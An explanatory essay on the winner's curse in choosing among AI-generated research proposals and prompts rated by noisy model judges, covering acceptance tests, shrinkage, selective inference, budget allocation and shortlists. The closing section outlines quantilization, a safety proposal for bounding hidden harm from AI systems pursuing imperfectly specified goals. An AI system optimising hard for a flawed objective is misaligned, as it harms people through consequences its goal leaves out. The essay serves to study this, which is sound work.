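Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own instructions, using 40 test questions. In one set of runs, he planted a harmful instruction, so that removing it was a large real improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help when checked on 120 other questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In other runs, there was no large improvement available and the models' answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% did not help. PACE made fewer than one change per run.

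Many of those unhelpful changes did no damage. Shawn counts a change as false if accuracy stayed the same or fell. The largest model made 13 false changes per run with no loss of accuracy, but the smallest lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw similar losses in their early runs but not in their preregistered ones.

PACE's guarantee covers one change at a time, so a run that tests 100 worthless changes could accept as many as five on average. The guarantee also assumes that the change was fixed before the test and that the questions are fresh. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of four rewrites first, or reusing questions from earlier rounds, breaks these assumptions.

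The rule is also hard to satisfy on a small test, because reaching 20 takes at least eight more wins than losses, which 16 questions rarely provide. When Hu and Tang tested single decisions, PACE gained only 0.02 points per decision with 16 questions. With 128 it gained 0.43, about the same as greedy acceptance at 0.50. Shawn recommends other settings when real gains are likely to be small and missing one would be worse than accepting a useless change, which may well be the case for a laboratory with few good proposals.

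### Measuring the result after the search

A stricter rule doesn't make the final score accurate, because a change that passes any test has probably been somewhat lucky on it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a method that leaves the search unchanged and measures its result afterwards. SIREN freezes the search's shortlist of versions, takes a new pool of questions, and splits the pool in half at random. It uses one half to decide how much weight each version gets and measures the weighted average on the other half. It then averages the results of ten such splits and calculates a confidence interval.

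Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open models on university-level mathematics and law questions. Scoring every version on the new pool and reporting the winner's score overstated their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's figures were within 0.2 points of the reference value on average.

That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value describes SIREN's own weighted mixture of versions. The weights are nearly equal, with a version that scores 10 points higher getting only about 10% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist average, and some of the winner's lead over it is real. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data performance of the version or mixture it described, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for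 SIREN. Winner reporting did well here partly because the search had never used these questions. SIREN spreads its weights because its confidence intervals become unreliable if it picks a single winner among nearly tied versions. SIREN has no guarantee for a search that keeps producing new candidates, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

Hu and Tang tried a simpler check, scoring only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. For loops with 16 test questions, this takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the loop uses. The check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The real gains in those loops averaged 6.2 points, so a single check of this size often can't show whether a loop produced a real gain. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would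 take a few hundred unused questions.

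## Correcting ratings by shrinking them towards the average

A laboratory cannot check a proposal until somebody carries it out, unlike a winning result, which it can check on unused questions. It can still lower the proposal's rating by shrinking it towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommended.

Besides the ratings, their method needs a description of the judge's errors and a *prior*, which describes how the true values in the group are distributed before anyone has rated them. Bayes' rule combines these with the ratings to give each proposal a *posterior mean*, the average true value of proposals with such ratings. The laboratory then chooses the proposal with the highest posterior mean, not the one with the highest rating.

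In the normal model, the posterior mean is

corrected value = group average + r × (rating − group average)

Moving ratings towards the average in this way is called *shrinkage*. The corrected rating is a weighted average of the original rating and the group average, with weights of 1/e² and 1/s², so the group average counts more when the judge is noisier. In the table of five proposals, the average was 6 and r was 0.5, so E's rating of 9 becomes 7.5. E's true value was 7, so the corrected rating is still half a point too high. The correction is right on average over many pools, but it can still be wrong for any one proposal.

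### Why the correction removes the disappointment

Write w_i for the posterior mean of proposal i. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the proof in a few lines.

1. Take any one set of ratings. The choice depends only on the ratings, so they determine which proposal, k, the laboratory picks.
2. Among all pools with those ratings, proposal k is worth w_k on average, because that is the definition of w_k.
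3. The difference between w_k and k's true value therefore averages zero for every set of ratings, and so it averages zero overall.

Step 2 fails for raw ratings. Even conditionally unbiased ratings, which are right on average for proposals of a given true quality, are not right on average for proposals of a given rating. Readers also discussed this difference in the comments on *How much do you believe your results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

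By the same argument, the corrected ranking leads to better choices. Any other rule based on the same ratings picks some proposal j, which is worth w_j on average, and w_j cannot exceed w_k. The proof requires the prior to match the pools that the laboratory faces, but it doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

### When the correction changes the decision

If the judge's errors are equally large for every proposal, the correction multiplies every lead over the average by the same r, so the ranking stays the same and the laboratory picks the same proposal. But the correction changes how that proposal compares with options outside the pool. In the earlier example of 100 proposals with s and e both 1, it reduces the top proposal's lead over the average from 3.55 to 1.77. A laboratory with a conventional project worth 2.5 on the same scale should carry out that project instead.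 A laboratory willing to pay $100,000 per unit of value should spend at most $177,000 on the proposal, not $355,000.

Shrinking can change the ranking of proposals when the errors in their ratings differ in size. Suppose one proposal extends a familiar method, so the judge can assess it well, and another is speculative. Both come from groups with an average of 0.

| Proposal | Rating | Rating error e | Spread of true values s | Reliability r | Corrected value |
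|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Speculative | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Speculative, from a more varied group | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The speculative proposal has twice the rating of the well-understood one, but its corrected value is lower if speculative proposals vary in value as much as ordinary ones. If they vary twice as much, a high rating is more likely to reflect a truly good proposal, and the speculative proposal wins. The two are tied when s is about 1.6. But if speculative proposals are also worth 0.5 less than ordinary ones on average, the corrected value in the last row drops from 1.0 to 0.75, and the well-understood proposal wins again.

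The blogger titotal simulated this for charities in *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026). The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50. With 30 charities, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, close to the 46 that the formula for normal distributions gives. titotal then made half of the charities speculative, with the same average effect but errors four times as large. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that charity was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate. The correction multiplied the well-understood estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, and choosing by the corrected values did better than either approach.

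In the simulation, the chooser knows which charities are speculative. If nobody knows which ratings are noisy, a higher rating can be a worse sign. One commenter in the forum thread *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this effect, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. For example, if a pool mixes equal numbers of proposals with errors of 0.5 and of 2, all with an s of 1, we can calculate that a proposal rated 2.25 above average has an expected value 0.86 above average. One rated 3.5 above average has an expected value only 0.80 above average, because nearly all the proposals with that rating are ones the judge cannot assess well.

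### Where the prior comes from

A laboratory can estimate the prior from the ratings. Their variance is the sum of s², the variance of the proposals' true values, and e², the variance of the judge's errors, so a laboratory that knows e² can subtract it to estimate s². Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. A *hierarchical model* similarly treats the group's average and spread as unknowns and estimates them along with the individual values. Smith and Winkler's version shrinks each rating towards a mixture of the average the analyst expected beforehand and the average of the ratings.

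A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) made up a puzzle in which each of ten boxes contains gold coins and has an estimate written on it. The first box says 50, which is exact. The others say 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. That difference has a variance of 66.5, and the nine estimates have a variance of 71.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so r is 0.07. The box marked 60 then has a corrected value of 49.4, slightly less than the 50 in the exact box. The exact box is the right choice, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other nine. But with only nine estimates to work from, a margin this small could easily have gone the other way.

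The error variance e is hard to estimate for language-model judges because rating the same proposals twice reveals only the random error. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 4 and repeated ratings suggest an error variance of 1. The laboratory would conclude that r is 0.75. If the judge also makes consistent errors with a variance of 2, the real r is 0.25. A proposal rated 4 points above average would then get a corrected lead of 3 points when it should get 1.

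*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an everyday example of a prior. The website BeerAdvocate ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. BeerAdvocate didn't explain why it chose ten rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed that the number had once been higher, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the site reduced it.

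The group whose average a rating should shrink towards is less clear for charities than for beers. Karnofsky asks whether the rating of a charity that treats parasitic worms should shrink towards the average for worm charities, health charities or all charities. A laboratory has the same problem with an AI-generated proposal. It could shrink the proposal's rating towards the average for the pool written for the same question, for everything that model has written or for all research in the field.

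A record of earlier proposals and their outcomes would answer some of these questions. It would also show whether the judge overrates the whole group, which can't be determined from the ratings alone. In the execution study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, for example, shrinking the AI ideas' ratings towards their average at the proposal stage would have left the forecasts almost 2 points too high on average.

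### What a wrong prior does

The normal formula shows how much a wrong guess about s matters. The table again uses 100 proposals with s and e both equal to 1, where the pick has a rating of 3.55 and is worth 1.77 more than average.

| Laboratory's assumption about s | Reliability it uses | Corrected value of pick | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −1.06 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0 |
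| 2 | 0.8 | 2.84 | +1.06 |
| No limit (flat prior) | 1 | 3.55 | +1.77 |

A *flat prior* treats every true value as equally plausible, so the posterior means equal the raw ratings. The proof that choosing by posterior means brings no disappointment assumes that true values really follow the prior, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out. For a flat prior, that means a very wide spread, in which errors would rarely decide which proposal came first. With an s of 10 and an e of 1, even the highest of 100 raw ratings would be only 0.25 too high. People who use a flat prior because they know little about the pool usually face a much narrower spread, so they keep most of the overstatement.

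A guess at r doesn't have to be accurate to improve the forecast. A guess r′ gives a better forecast than no correction whenever it lies between 2r − 1 and 1. If the true r is 0.5 or less, any partial shrinkage therefore helps, provided that the group average is right and the errors are equally large. The reliabilities estimated earlier for model judges are well below 0.5. A guessed prior is much riskier when it decides between groups, as with the speculative proposal, which won or lost depending on s.

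Shrinkage can also go too far if the judge has already allowed for its own uncertainty. A judge asked to predict a proposal's final score may give modest ratings because most proposals fail. Those ratings are already partly corrected, and correcting them again treats them as less informative than they are.

### The dispute over guesswork

Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". One commenter replied that it was not obvious which prior to use, and another suggested that the method might only hide old mistakes. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky were both writing for effective altruists, people who try to find out where money and effort do the most good. Effective altruists often compare well-tested charities with speculative ones, so the choice of prior can determine which charities get the money.

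Karnofsky argued that any rough estimate of a charity's value needs a Bayesian adjustment, but that people can rarely make a reasonable one with an explicit formula, and that most attempts adjust far too little. If the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate X with an error as large as X has a corrected value of X/(X² + 1). This is 0.5 for an estimate of 1 but only about 0.1 for an estimate of 10. On this view, a vague claim of an enormous benefit deserves less weight than a vague claim of a moderate one.

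That conclusion depends on a normal prior, under which a true value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less common than an average one. Someone who thinks a few proposals are worth vastly more than the rest should use a prior with a heavier tail, which shrinks large estimates much less. Stating the prior explicitly at least lets readers see such assumptions.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former research analyst at GiveWell, is the main attack on the method. "Wrong-way reduction" is the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has. The analyst accepts that shrinkage may work very well for organisations with plenty of data on both their forecasts and the outcomes. Most philanthropy has no such data, and the analyst writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".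 As an example, the analyst first put the probability of a forecast about simulating human brains on computers at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A prior built on numbers like these would produce precise corrections with no basis. The analyst also objects to Karnofsky's reliance on intuition, because anyone who can describe a prior can also do the calculation. If a person's intuition doesn't amount to a prior, the adjustment is ordinary critical thinking and shouldn't be called Bayesian.

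The practical disagreement was smaller than it appears from the argument. The post advised looking for options that seem good under several different models, asking experts who think differently, and funding work whose results people can observe. In the forum thread about the post, one reader could not recall anyone at GiveWell who would disagree with this advice. The analyst replied that they mostly agreed with Karnofsky but wanted people to be more sceptical of conclusions based on guessed probabilities. The reader worried more about people who used no numbers at all.

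titotal took up the question again in 2026 and concluded that the correction works perfectly in a simulation but is very hard to apply, since every input it needs is another possible source of error. GiveWell does not correct explicitly for the curse, partly because of these difficulties, and believes that its close scrutiny of charities reduces the problem. It does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to one trial. titotal warns that a general correction on top of this would count the same doubt twice, but is not fully convinced that scrutinising each charity separately is enough.

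In *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026), Andrew Gelman praises titotal's post for its clear explanation but gives no opinion on guessed priors. His 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu estimates the correction from the data in two ways. One is a hierarchical model. The other, the parametric bootstrap, treats the ratings as if they were the true values, simulates new ratings with fresh errors, and measures how far the winners' new ratings exceed the values used to simulate them. In the normal model, when the proposals are equally good, this simple version captures only about 71% of the overstatement, because the ratings are more spread out than the true values they stand in for. Neither method helps a person who has only one rough estimate and no group to compare it with, the case that worried the former analyst.

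Gelman argues that the curse distorts the forecast but not the choice. This holds when the errors are similar, but not in cases like titotal's speculative charities. A guessed prior is therefore a reasonable way to set a budget for a single pool rated by one judge. When choosing between familiar and speculative proposals, a laboratory would do better to work out which values of s would reverse the choice and check whether it has any evidence about them.

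### Inference on winners

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* does not use a prior. It treats the true values as fixed and finds the true value that would make the winner's rating unsurprising, given that it won. A winner's rating must be higher than the runner-up's, so the method compares it only with other ratings the winner could have received above that level.

Suppose the top rating is 3.0 and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The corrected value in the table is the true value at which the winner's rating would be above 3.0 half of the time, counting only the cases where it beat the runner-up.

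| Runner-up's rating | Corrected value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.97 |
| 2.5 | 1.93 |
| 2.9 | −3.84 |

A clear winner keeps almost all of its rating. After a near tie, the method gives an absurd answer, and its confidence intervals can become extremely wide. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains why by rewriting the method as a test. A proposal's p-value is the chance that a worthless proposal would get at least as high a rating, and for worthless proposals it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the winner is worthless, its p-value is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the runner-up's p-value. To pass at the 10% level, the winner needs a p-value less than a tenth of the runner-up's. A winner with a p-value of 0.004 fails if the runner-up's is 0.02, although it would pass a simple test that allows for ten candidates by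 requiring a p-value below 0.01.

Near ties are common in large pools. With 100 proposals and s and e both 1, the top rating is only about 0.5 above the second on average. Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid that combines this method with a *simultaneous* interval, one wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. For 100 candidates, a 90% simultaneous interval extends about 3.3 standard errors either side of the rating, compared with 1.6 for a proposal chosen in advance.

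*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that simultaneous intervals stay just as wide even when the winner is obvious, and that the hybrid never quite returns to the ordinary interval. It offers a method that concentrates on the winner and its close rivals. None of these methods uses the group average, which helps when nobody can agree on a group but ignores useful information when a laboratory has a hundred proposals from the same generator. They also don't change which proposal is chosen, and they treat the judge's ratings as unbiased, so a consistent error remains in the corrected figure.

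### Bayesian hybrid shrinkage

A normal prior can shrink the ratings of the best proposals too much if a few are truly exceptional. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this problem, developed at Meta. Meta runs many experiments on changes to its products and launches the changes that look best, so the measured effects of the launched changes are too high on average.

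Their method estimates a general spread s from past experiments, then adjusts it for each new one. With a prior average of 0, it replaces s² with (x² + s²)/4, where x is the measured effect. The method therefore treats a large effect as evidence that the experiment comes from a wider distribution, and shrinks that effect less. The table compares this with ordinary shrinkage when s and e are both 1.

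| Measured effect | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

In simulations where the prior was right, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias completely and did best. When true effects had heavy tails, it could do worse than no correction, while the hybrid method beat the uncorrected estimates throughout. Mudd and colleagues then tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average distance between an estimate and the repeated result was 12% smaller with ordinary shrinkage than without correction, and 21% smaller with the hybrid method. The confidence intervals of the uncorrected estimates were roughly accurate, which suggests that selection had not distorted these experiments much.

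Hybrid shrinkage is less suitable for a judge's ratings of research proposals, because it treats an extreme rating as a sign of an exceptional proposal. That is reasonable for Meta's experiments, where each result averages over about 940 users or groups of users and very large errors are rare. But if the judge's errors have heavy tails, an extreme rating probably reflects a large error instead. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a proposal rated 10 above average was worth only 0.4 more than average, but the method would put it at 8.9. Even with normal errors, it would reduce the overstatement of 1.77 in the pool of 100 proposals by only about 0.8.

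Mudd and colleagues also show that Bayesian shrinkage needs no further adjustment for selection when a laboratory rates many different proposals once each and chooses among them, because the prior already accounts for it. The laboratory does need an extra correction if it tests one proposal repeatedly and keeps only the favourable results. Suppose it rates an average proposal ten times, with s and e both 1, and records only the highest rating, which can be expected to be 1.54 above average. Ordinary shrinkage halves this to 0.77, although the proposal is worth no more than average. Averaging all ten ratings before shrinking would avoid the error, but the laboratory can do this only if its system has kept the other nine.

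## Dividing effort between more candidates and better checks

Shrinking the ratings lowers what a laboratory expects from its top proposal but usually doesn't change which proposal ranks first. To find a better proposal, or to learn what the chosen one is worth, the laboratory needs more information. With a fixed budget, it can rate more proposals, rate fewer proposals several times each, or carry some of them out.

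### A second rating that played no part in the choice

Suppose a laboratory picks the top proposal from one set of ratings, A, and then gets a fresh rating, B, of that proposal. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that B is right on average if the errors in A and B are independent. The choice depends only on A. For any given proposal, the error in B averages zero whatever the ratings in A were, so it also averages zero for the proposal ranked first in A. In the table of five proposals, fresh ratings of E would average 7, its true value, not the 9 that ranked it first. This method needs no prior and no estimate of s or e.

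A laboratory that gets the second rating after choosing needs only one extra rating. If it already has two ratings of every proposal, setting one aside for the forecast lowers the expected value of its pick. Take 100 proposals with s = 1 and e = 3. If the laboratory picks the proposal with the highest average of the two ratings, the pick is worth 1.07 more than the average proposal, but its average rating is 4.8 too high. If it chooses with one set of ratings and keeps the other for the forecast, the forecast is right on average, but the pick is worth only 0.79 more than the average proposal. Hu and Tang's select-then-confirm loops had the same drawback when they split 16 test questions in two. The post also describes work by Van Hasselt, who compared using most of the data to choose with using most of it to estimate, and concluded that neither is best in every case.

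A fresh rating that is right on average can also be far off for a single proposal. With an e of 3, it typically misses the true value by 3. Shrinking the original rating, with s and e known, gives a forecast that typically misses by 0.95, which is about as accurate as the average of ten fresh ratings. Fresh ratings are mainly useful when the laboratory doesn't trust its estimates of s and e.

It is hard to get a second rating whose errors are independent of the first's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, the figure Kohli found for model judges, the second rating is overstated by 39% as much as the first. In the pool of 100, the first rating is 7.1 too high on average, and the second would still be 2.8 too high. A laboratory can also reintroduce the curse by dropping the proposal when the second rating disappoints, moving to the runner-up and stopping at the first good second rating,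 because the second rating is then part of the choice.

### Nine hundred ratings

Suppose a laboratory can collect 900 ratings, again with s = 1 and e = 3, and the errors are independent, even between ratings of the same proposal. Averaging m ratings divides the error variance by m, so the reliability of the average is m/(m + 9). The normal formula then gives the value of the pick for each way of dividing the ratings among proposals.

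| Candidates | Ratings of each | Reliability of the average | True value of pick above pool average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.77 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.67 | 1.84 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.1 |

Rating every candidate once is the worst plan in the table, even though its winner looks by far the most impressive. The best plan is to rate about 50 candidates 18 times each, but anything from 30 to 100 candidates does nearly as well. With only 90 ratings, it is best to rate about 15 candidates six times each, which gives a pick worth 1.1. With 9,000, it is best to rate about 290 candidates 31 times each, which gives a pick worth 2.5.

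The table does not count writing the proposals against the budget. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which concerns choosing among a model's replies, describes how extra candidates raise the score but use more computation. If writing a proposal and checking it for duplicates uses as much of the budget as ten ratings, the best plan for the same total budget is 25 to 30 candidates with 20 to 25 ratings each, and the pick is worth 1.70.

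Shared errors change the advice more. With a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two ratings of the same proposal, rating 100 candidates nine times each gives a pick worth 1.1. Rating ten candidates ninety times each gives 0.7, which is less than rating 900 candidates once. The best plan is to rate about 225 candidates four times each, and it gives only 1.15. More ratings from a panel of similar judges soon add almost nothing, and a laboratory at that point needs a different kind of check.

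*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* studies the same trade-off for prompts, dividing a fixed number of evaluations between more prompts and more test questions. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, the best split put almost all the evaluations into more questions. On a task with room to improve, trying more prompts kept helping. The normal model gives the same pattern, because prompts near the ceiling differ little. If s were a third as large in the 900-rating example, the best number of candidates would drop from about 50 to about 15.

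### Shortlists

Giving every candidate the same number of ratings wastes most of them on proposals that clearly won't be chosen. In *staged selection*, a low-effort check of the whole pool produces a shortlist, and only the shortlist gets a check that takes more effort.

With the same 900 independent ratings, a laboratory could rate 300 candidates once, keep the top 30 and rate each of those 20 more times. The shortlisted proposals are worth 0.55 more than the average candidate, and the one with the best new ratings is worth about 2.15 more, compared with 1.84 for the best single-stage plan. The winner's new average is still about 0.8 too high, because the laboratory used it to choose, so an unbiased forecast would need another rating.

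The two stages can use different judges. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, a model judge with a reliability of 0.10 keeps 100 of them, and an expert with a reliability of 0.56 rates those. TASTE's raw accuracies implied both reliabilities. The proposal the expert rates highest is then worth about 2.3, compared with 1.9 if the 100 had been a random sample. The TASTE results are also consistent with the model's ratings containing no information. In that case the expert is choosing from a random sample, and the laboratory has lost only the cost of the extra drafts. A judge too unreliable to pick the winner can therefore still be useful as a filter, unless it tends to give the best proposals low ratings.

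However, more ratings in the second stage can't recover a good proposal that the filter rejected. In the example with 300 candidates, the truly best proposal reaches the shortlist only about one time in three. Using a different kind of judge in the second stage only partly corrects a shared blind spot, because that judge can reject proposals that the model overrated but can't recover those that it underrated and left off the shortlist.

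### How ranking-and-selection methods divide a budget

Researchers who compare designs by computer simulation have studied this problem for decades under the name *ranking and selection*. Each run gives a noisy estimate of a design's quality, and the researchers must decide how many runs to give each design.

*Sequential halving* is the simplest method. It divides the budget equally among rounds, splits each round's ratings equally among the surviving candidates, and drops the worse half after each round. With 128 candidates, there are seven rounds of 128 ratings, or 896 in total. Each candidate gets one rating in the first round, the 64 survivors get two each in the second, and the two finalists get 64 each in the last. In the running example, by a rough calculation, the pick is about 2.2 above average, slightly better than with the two-stage shortlist. The method requires no estimate of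 s or e.

*Optimal computing budget allocation*, which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in the mid-1990s, uses the results so far to decide where the next runs should go. It starts with a few runs of every design, then allocates more in proportion to

(σ_i / δ_i)²

where σ_i is the standard deviation of a single run of design i and δ_i is the gap between design i and the current leader. If all designs are equally noisy, one that trails by 1 point gets nine times as many runs as one that trails by 3. The leader gets extra runs because every comparison involves it. With nine equally noisy rivals equally far behind, it gets three times as many as each of them. The procedure then updates the estimates and repeats the calculation until the budget runs out.

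The rule aims to maximise the probability of choosing the best design, which is a slightly wrong goal when the proposals are similar. If two leaders are almost tied, most of the budget goes to comparing them, although the laboratory would lose almost no value by choosing the wrong one. A variant of the method minimises the average value lost instead.

Most of these procedures were designed for a modest number of alternatives. *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2017) uses extreme value theory to study how they behave when there are many. It extends a 1967 result by Robbins and Siegmund from picking the best of many normally distributed alternatives to picking a subset, which is closer to drawing up a shortlist.

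All these methods assume that repeating a run reduces the error. This is true of a simulation with fresh random numbers but only partly true of a model judge, so a laboratory should first find out what kind of repetition helps. *A framework for optimizing the cost and performance of concept testing* does this for market research. It separates the error in consumers' ratings of product ideas by source, such as the respondents, the questions and the occasion, and looks for the cheapest design that reaches a required reliability. If most of the error in ratings of research proposals came from differences between judges, asking one judge ten times would be a poor use of money.

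### Dahan and Mendelson's model of concept testing

Companies developing products face the same question as a laboratory with a proposal generator, since they can draw up many concepts but must pay to test each one. In *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, Dahan and Mendelson (2001) treat testing as a search for the most profitable design and ask how many tests a company should run in parallel. They assume that profits follow an extreme-value distribution, so the best of n draws follows the same distribution as a single draw, only shifted or stretched. This makes the best number of tests easy to calculate.

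Suppose each test costs c and reveals a concept's profit exactly. The company chooses the number of concepts to test, n, to maximise the expected profit of the best concept minus cn. The best n depends on the upper tail of the profit distribution. The table works out one simple case for each type of tail.

| Profits of the concepts | Expected best of n | Best number of tests | Change in number if c halves | Change in total spending if c halves |
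|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a ceiling L | L − D/n | √(D/c) | +41% | −29% |
| Have a light tail (Gumbel distribution) | a + b ln n | b/c | +100% | none |
| Have a heavy tail | A√n | A²/(4c²) | +300% | +100% |

In the light-tailed case, b measures how widely profits vary. If b is $50,000 and a test costs $1,000, the company should test 50 concepts. If the cost drops to $100, it should test 500 and still spend $50,000. The best concept is worth about $115,000 more on average as a result. Cheaper tests reduce total spending when profits have a ceiling and increase it when a few concepts are worth vastly more than the rest. Dahan and Mendelson conclude that how cheaper tests affect the number of concepts tested and total spending depends on the tail and on the ratio of scale to cost, which is b/c in the light-tailed case.

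If the value of research ideas is heavy-tailed, as many people believe, being able to generate proposals easily would be a reason to put much more effort into testing them. But a laboratory with a few dozen finished projects has little evidence about whether the tail is heavy, because that depends on rare cases and the laboratory will have seen hardly any.

The calculation also assumes exact tests. In the normal model, a judge with an r of 0.1 gains only about a third as much from an extra candidate as a perfect judge. The best kind of test depends on how idea quality and test errors are distributed. If a few ideas are enormous successes, a small, crude test is enough to find them, so many small tests do better than a few large ones. If the ideas differ only slightly, small tests mostly select noise. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the ideas are not, many crude tests will mostly select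 ideas with enormous errors in their results.

*Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements* analyses companies that evaluate prototypes one after another with cheap, imprecise tests. It finds that launching a prototype other than the one with the best evaluation can be the right decision, which is never the case when all the tests are exact. It also finds that precise measurement is worth most when the company's initial uncertainty is moderate. Precision follows the same pattern in the normal model. With ten candidates, reducing e from 3 to 1 makes the pick 0.2 better if s is 0.5, 1.1 better if s is 3, and 0.6 better if s is 10. This is because there is little to gain from telling nearly identical candidates apart, and even a crude test can separate very different ones.

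### Carrying out proposals that the judge rated low

All the calculations above need a value for r, and a laboratory learns little about r if it carries out only its top-rated proposals. It could instead carry out a random sample of the whole pool, including low-rated proposals, and compare the outcomes with the ratings.

The average gap between ratings and outcomes shows how much the judge overrates the whole group. If e is 1 and the outcomes are accurate, ten projects are enough to measure that gap to within about 0.3. The correlation between ratings and outcomes, which is √r, takes far more projects to measure. If 20 projects show a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. With 100 projects, it is still 0.11 to 0.47. At the 103 hours per project that Si and colleagues' participants needed, 100 projects would take one person about five years of full-time work.

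A more efficient sample takes half of its projects from the top tenth of the ratings and half from the bottom tenth. Under the normal model, it measures r as precisely as a random sample about three times as large, because its ratings are further apart. The laboratory would have carried out some of the top group anyway. This sampling method works only if outcomes rise steadily with ratings, so it is sensible to add a few projects from the middle and the very top to check for heavy-tailed errors.

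The laboratory loses the value of the better projects it gave up. If its normal pick is worth 1.8 more than average, it loses 1.8 on average for each random project and more for each one from the bottom tenth. In return, it gets better forecasts and learns whether its judge is worth using, though its pick from the current pool is no better. Luck in how the projects turn out also makes the judge look less reliable than it is. What the laboratory learns may stop applying when it switches to a new generator or judge, which now happens several times a year.

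### Funding several proposals

A laboratory can also fund several top-rated proposals and keep the best result. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, which studies when research managers should pursue several approaches at once, gives three benefits: better information for the decision, more options, and protection against one approach failing. The manager continues the approaches until one is clearly best.

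Funding several top-rated proposals instead of one helps more when the judge is poor. If a judge with an r of 0.1 rates 100 proposals, the top-rated one is worth 0.8 more than average. The top five are worth 0.64 more on average, but the best of them is worth about 1.75 more, because their true values still vary almost as much as those of the whole pool. With an r of 0.9, the top-rated proposal is worth 2.38 more than average and the best of all 100 is worth 2.51 more, so funding another four adds at most 0.13. Laboratories that rely on model judges are much closer to the first case.

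Funding five proposals costs five times as much, though the laboratory can save money through staged selection, by starting with small pilots and stopping the weak ones early. The gain also shrinks if the five proposals are similar. If the remaining uncertainty about their values has a correlation of 0.9, the best of the five is only about 0.35 better than their average, compared with 1.1 if the values are independent. Testing five drugs based on the same theory of a disease protects the laboratory if one drug is bad, but not if the theory is wrong. Picking the top proposal from each of several groups would give more protection but slightly lower the ratings of the chosen proposals.

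Funding several proposals, say five, reduces the loss from wrong choices, but the ratings are still inflated, so all five will probably do worse than predicted. The best of five noisy results is also overstated, so a laboratory that reports it needs to repeat the experiment.

### Drawing at random from the top

A laboratory could draw a proposal at random from the top-rated tenth instead of always taking the top one. AI safety researchers call this *quantilization*. Jessica Taylor proposed it for AI systems whose stated goals leave out something that matters, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015). A *quantilizer* ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a human might take.

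Taylor proved that a 0.1-quantilizer causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as drawing from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Drawing from the top tenth makes each action in it ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest, so an action's hidden harm, however large, can contribute at most ten times as much to the average as it did before. MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm. Always taking the top action has no such limit, because it can make a very rare action certain.

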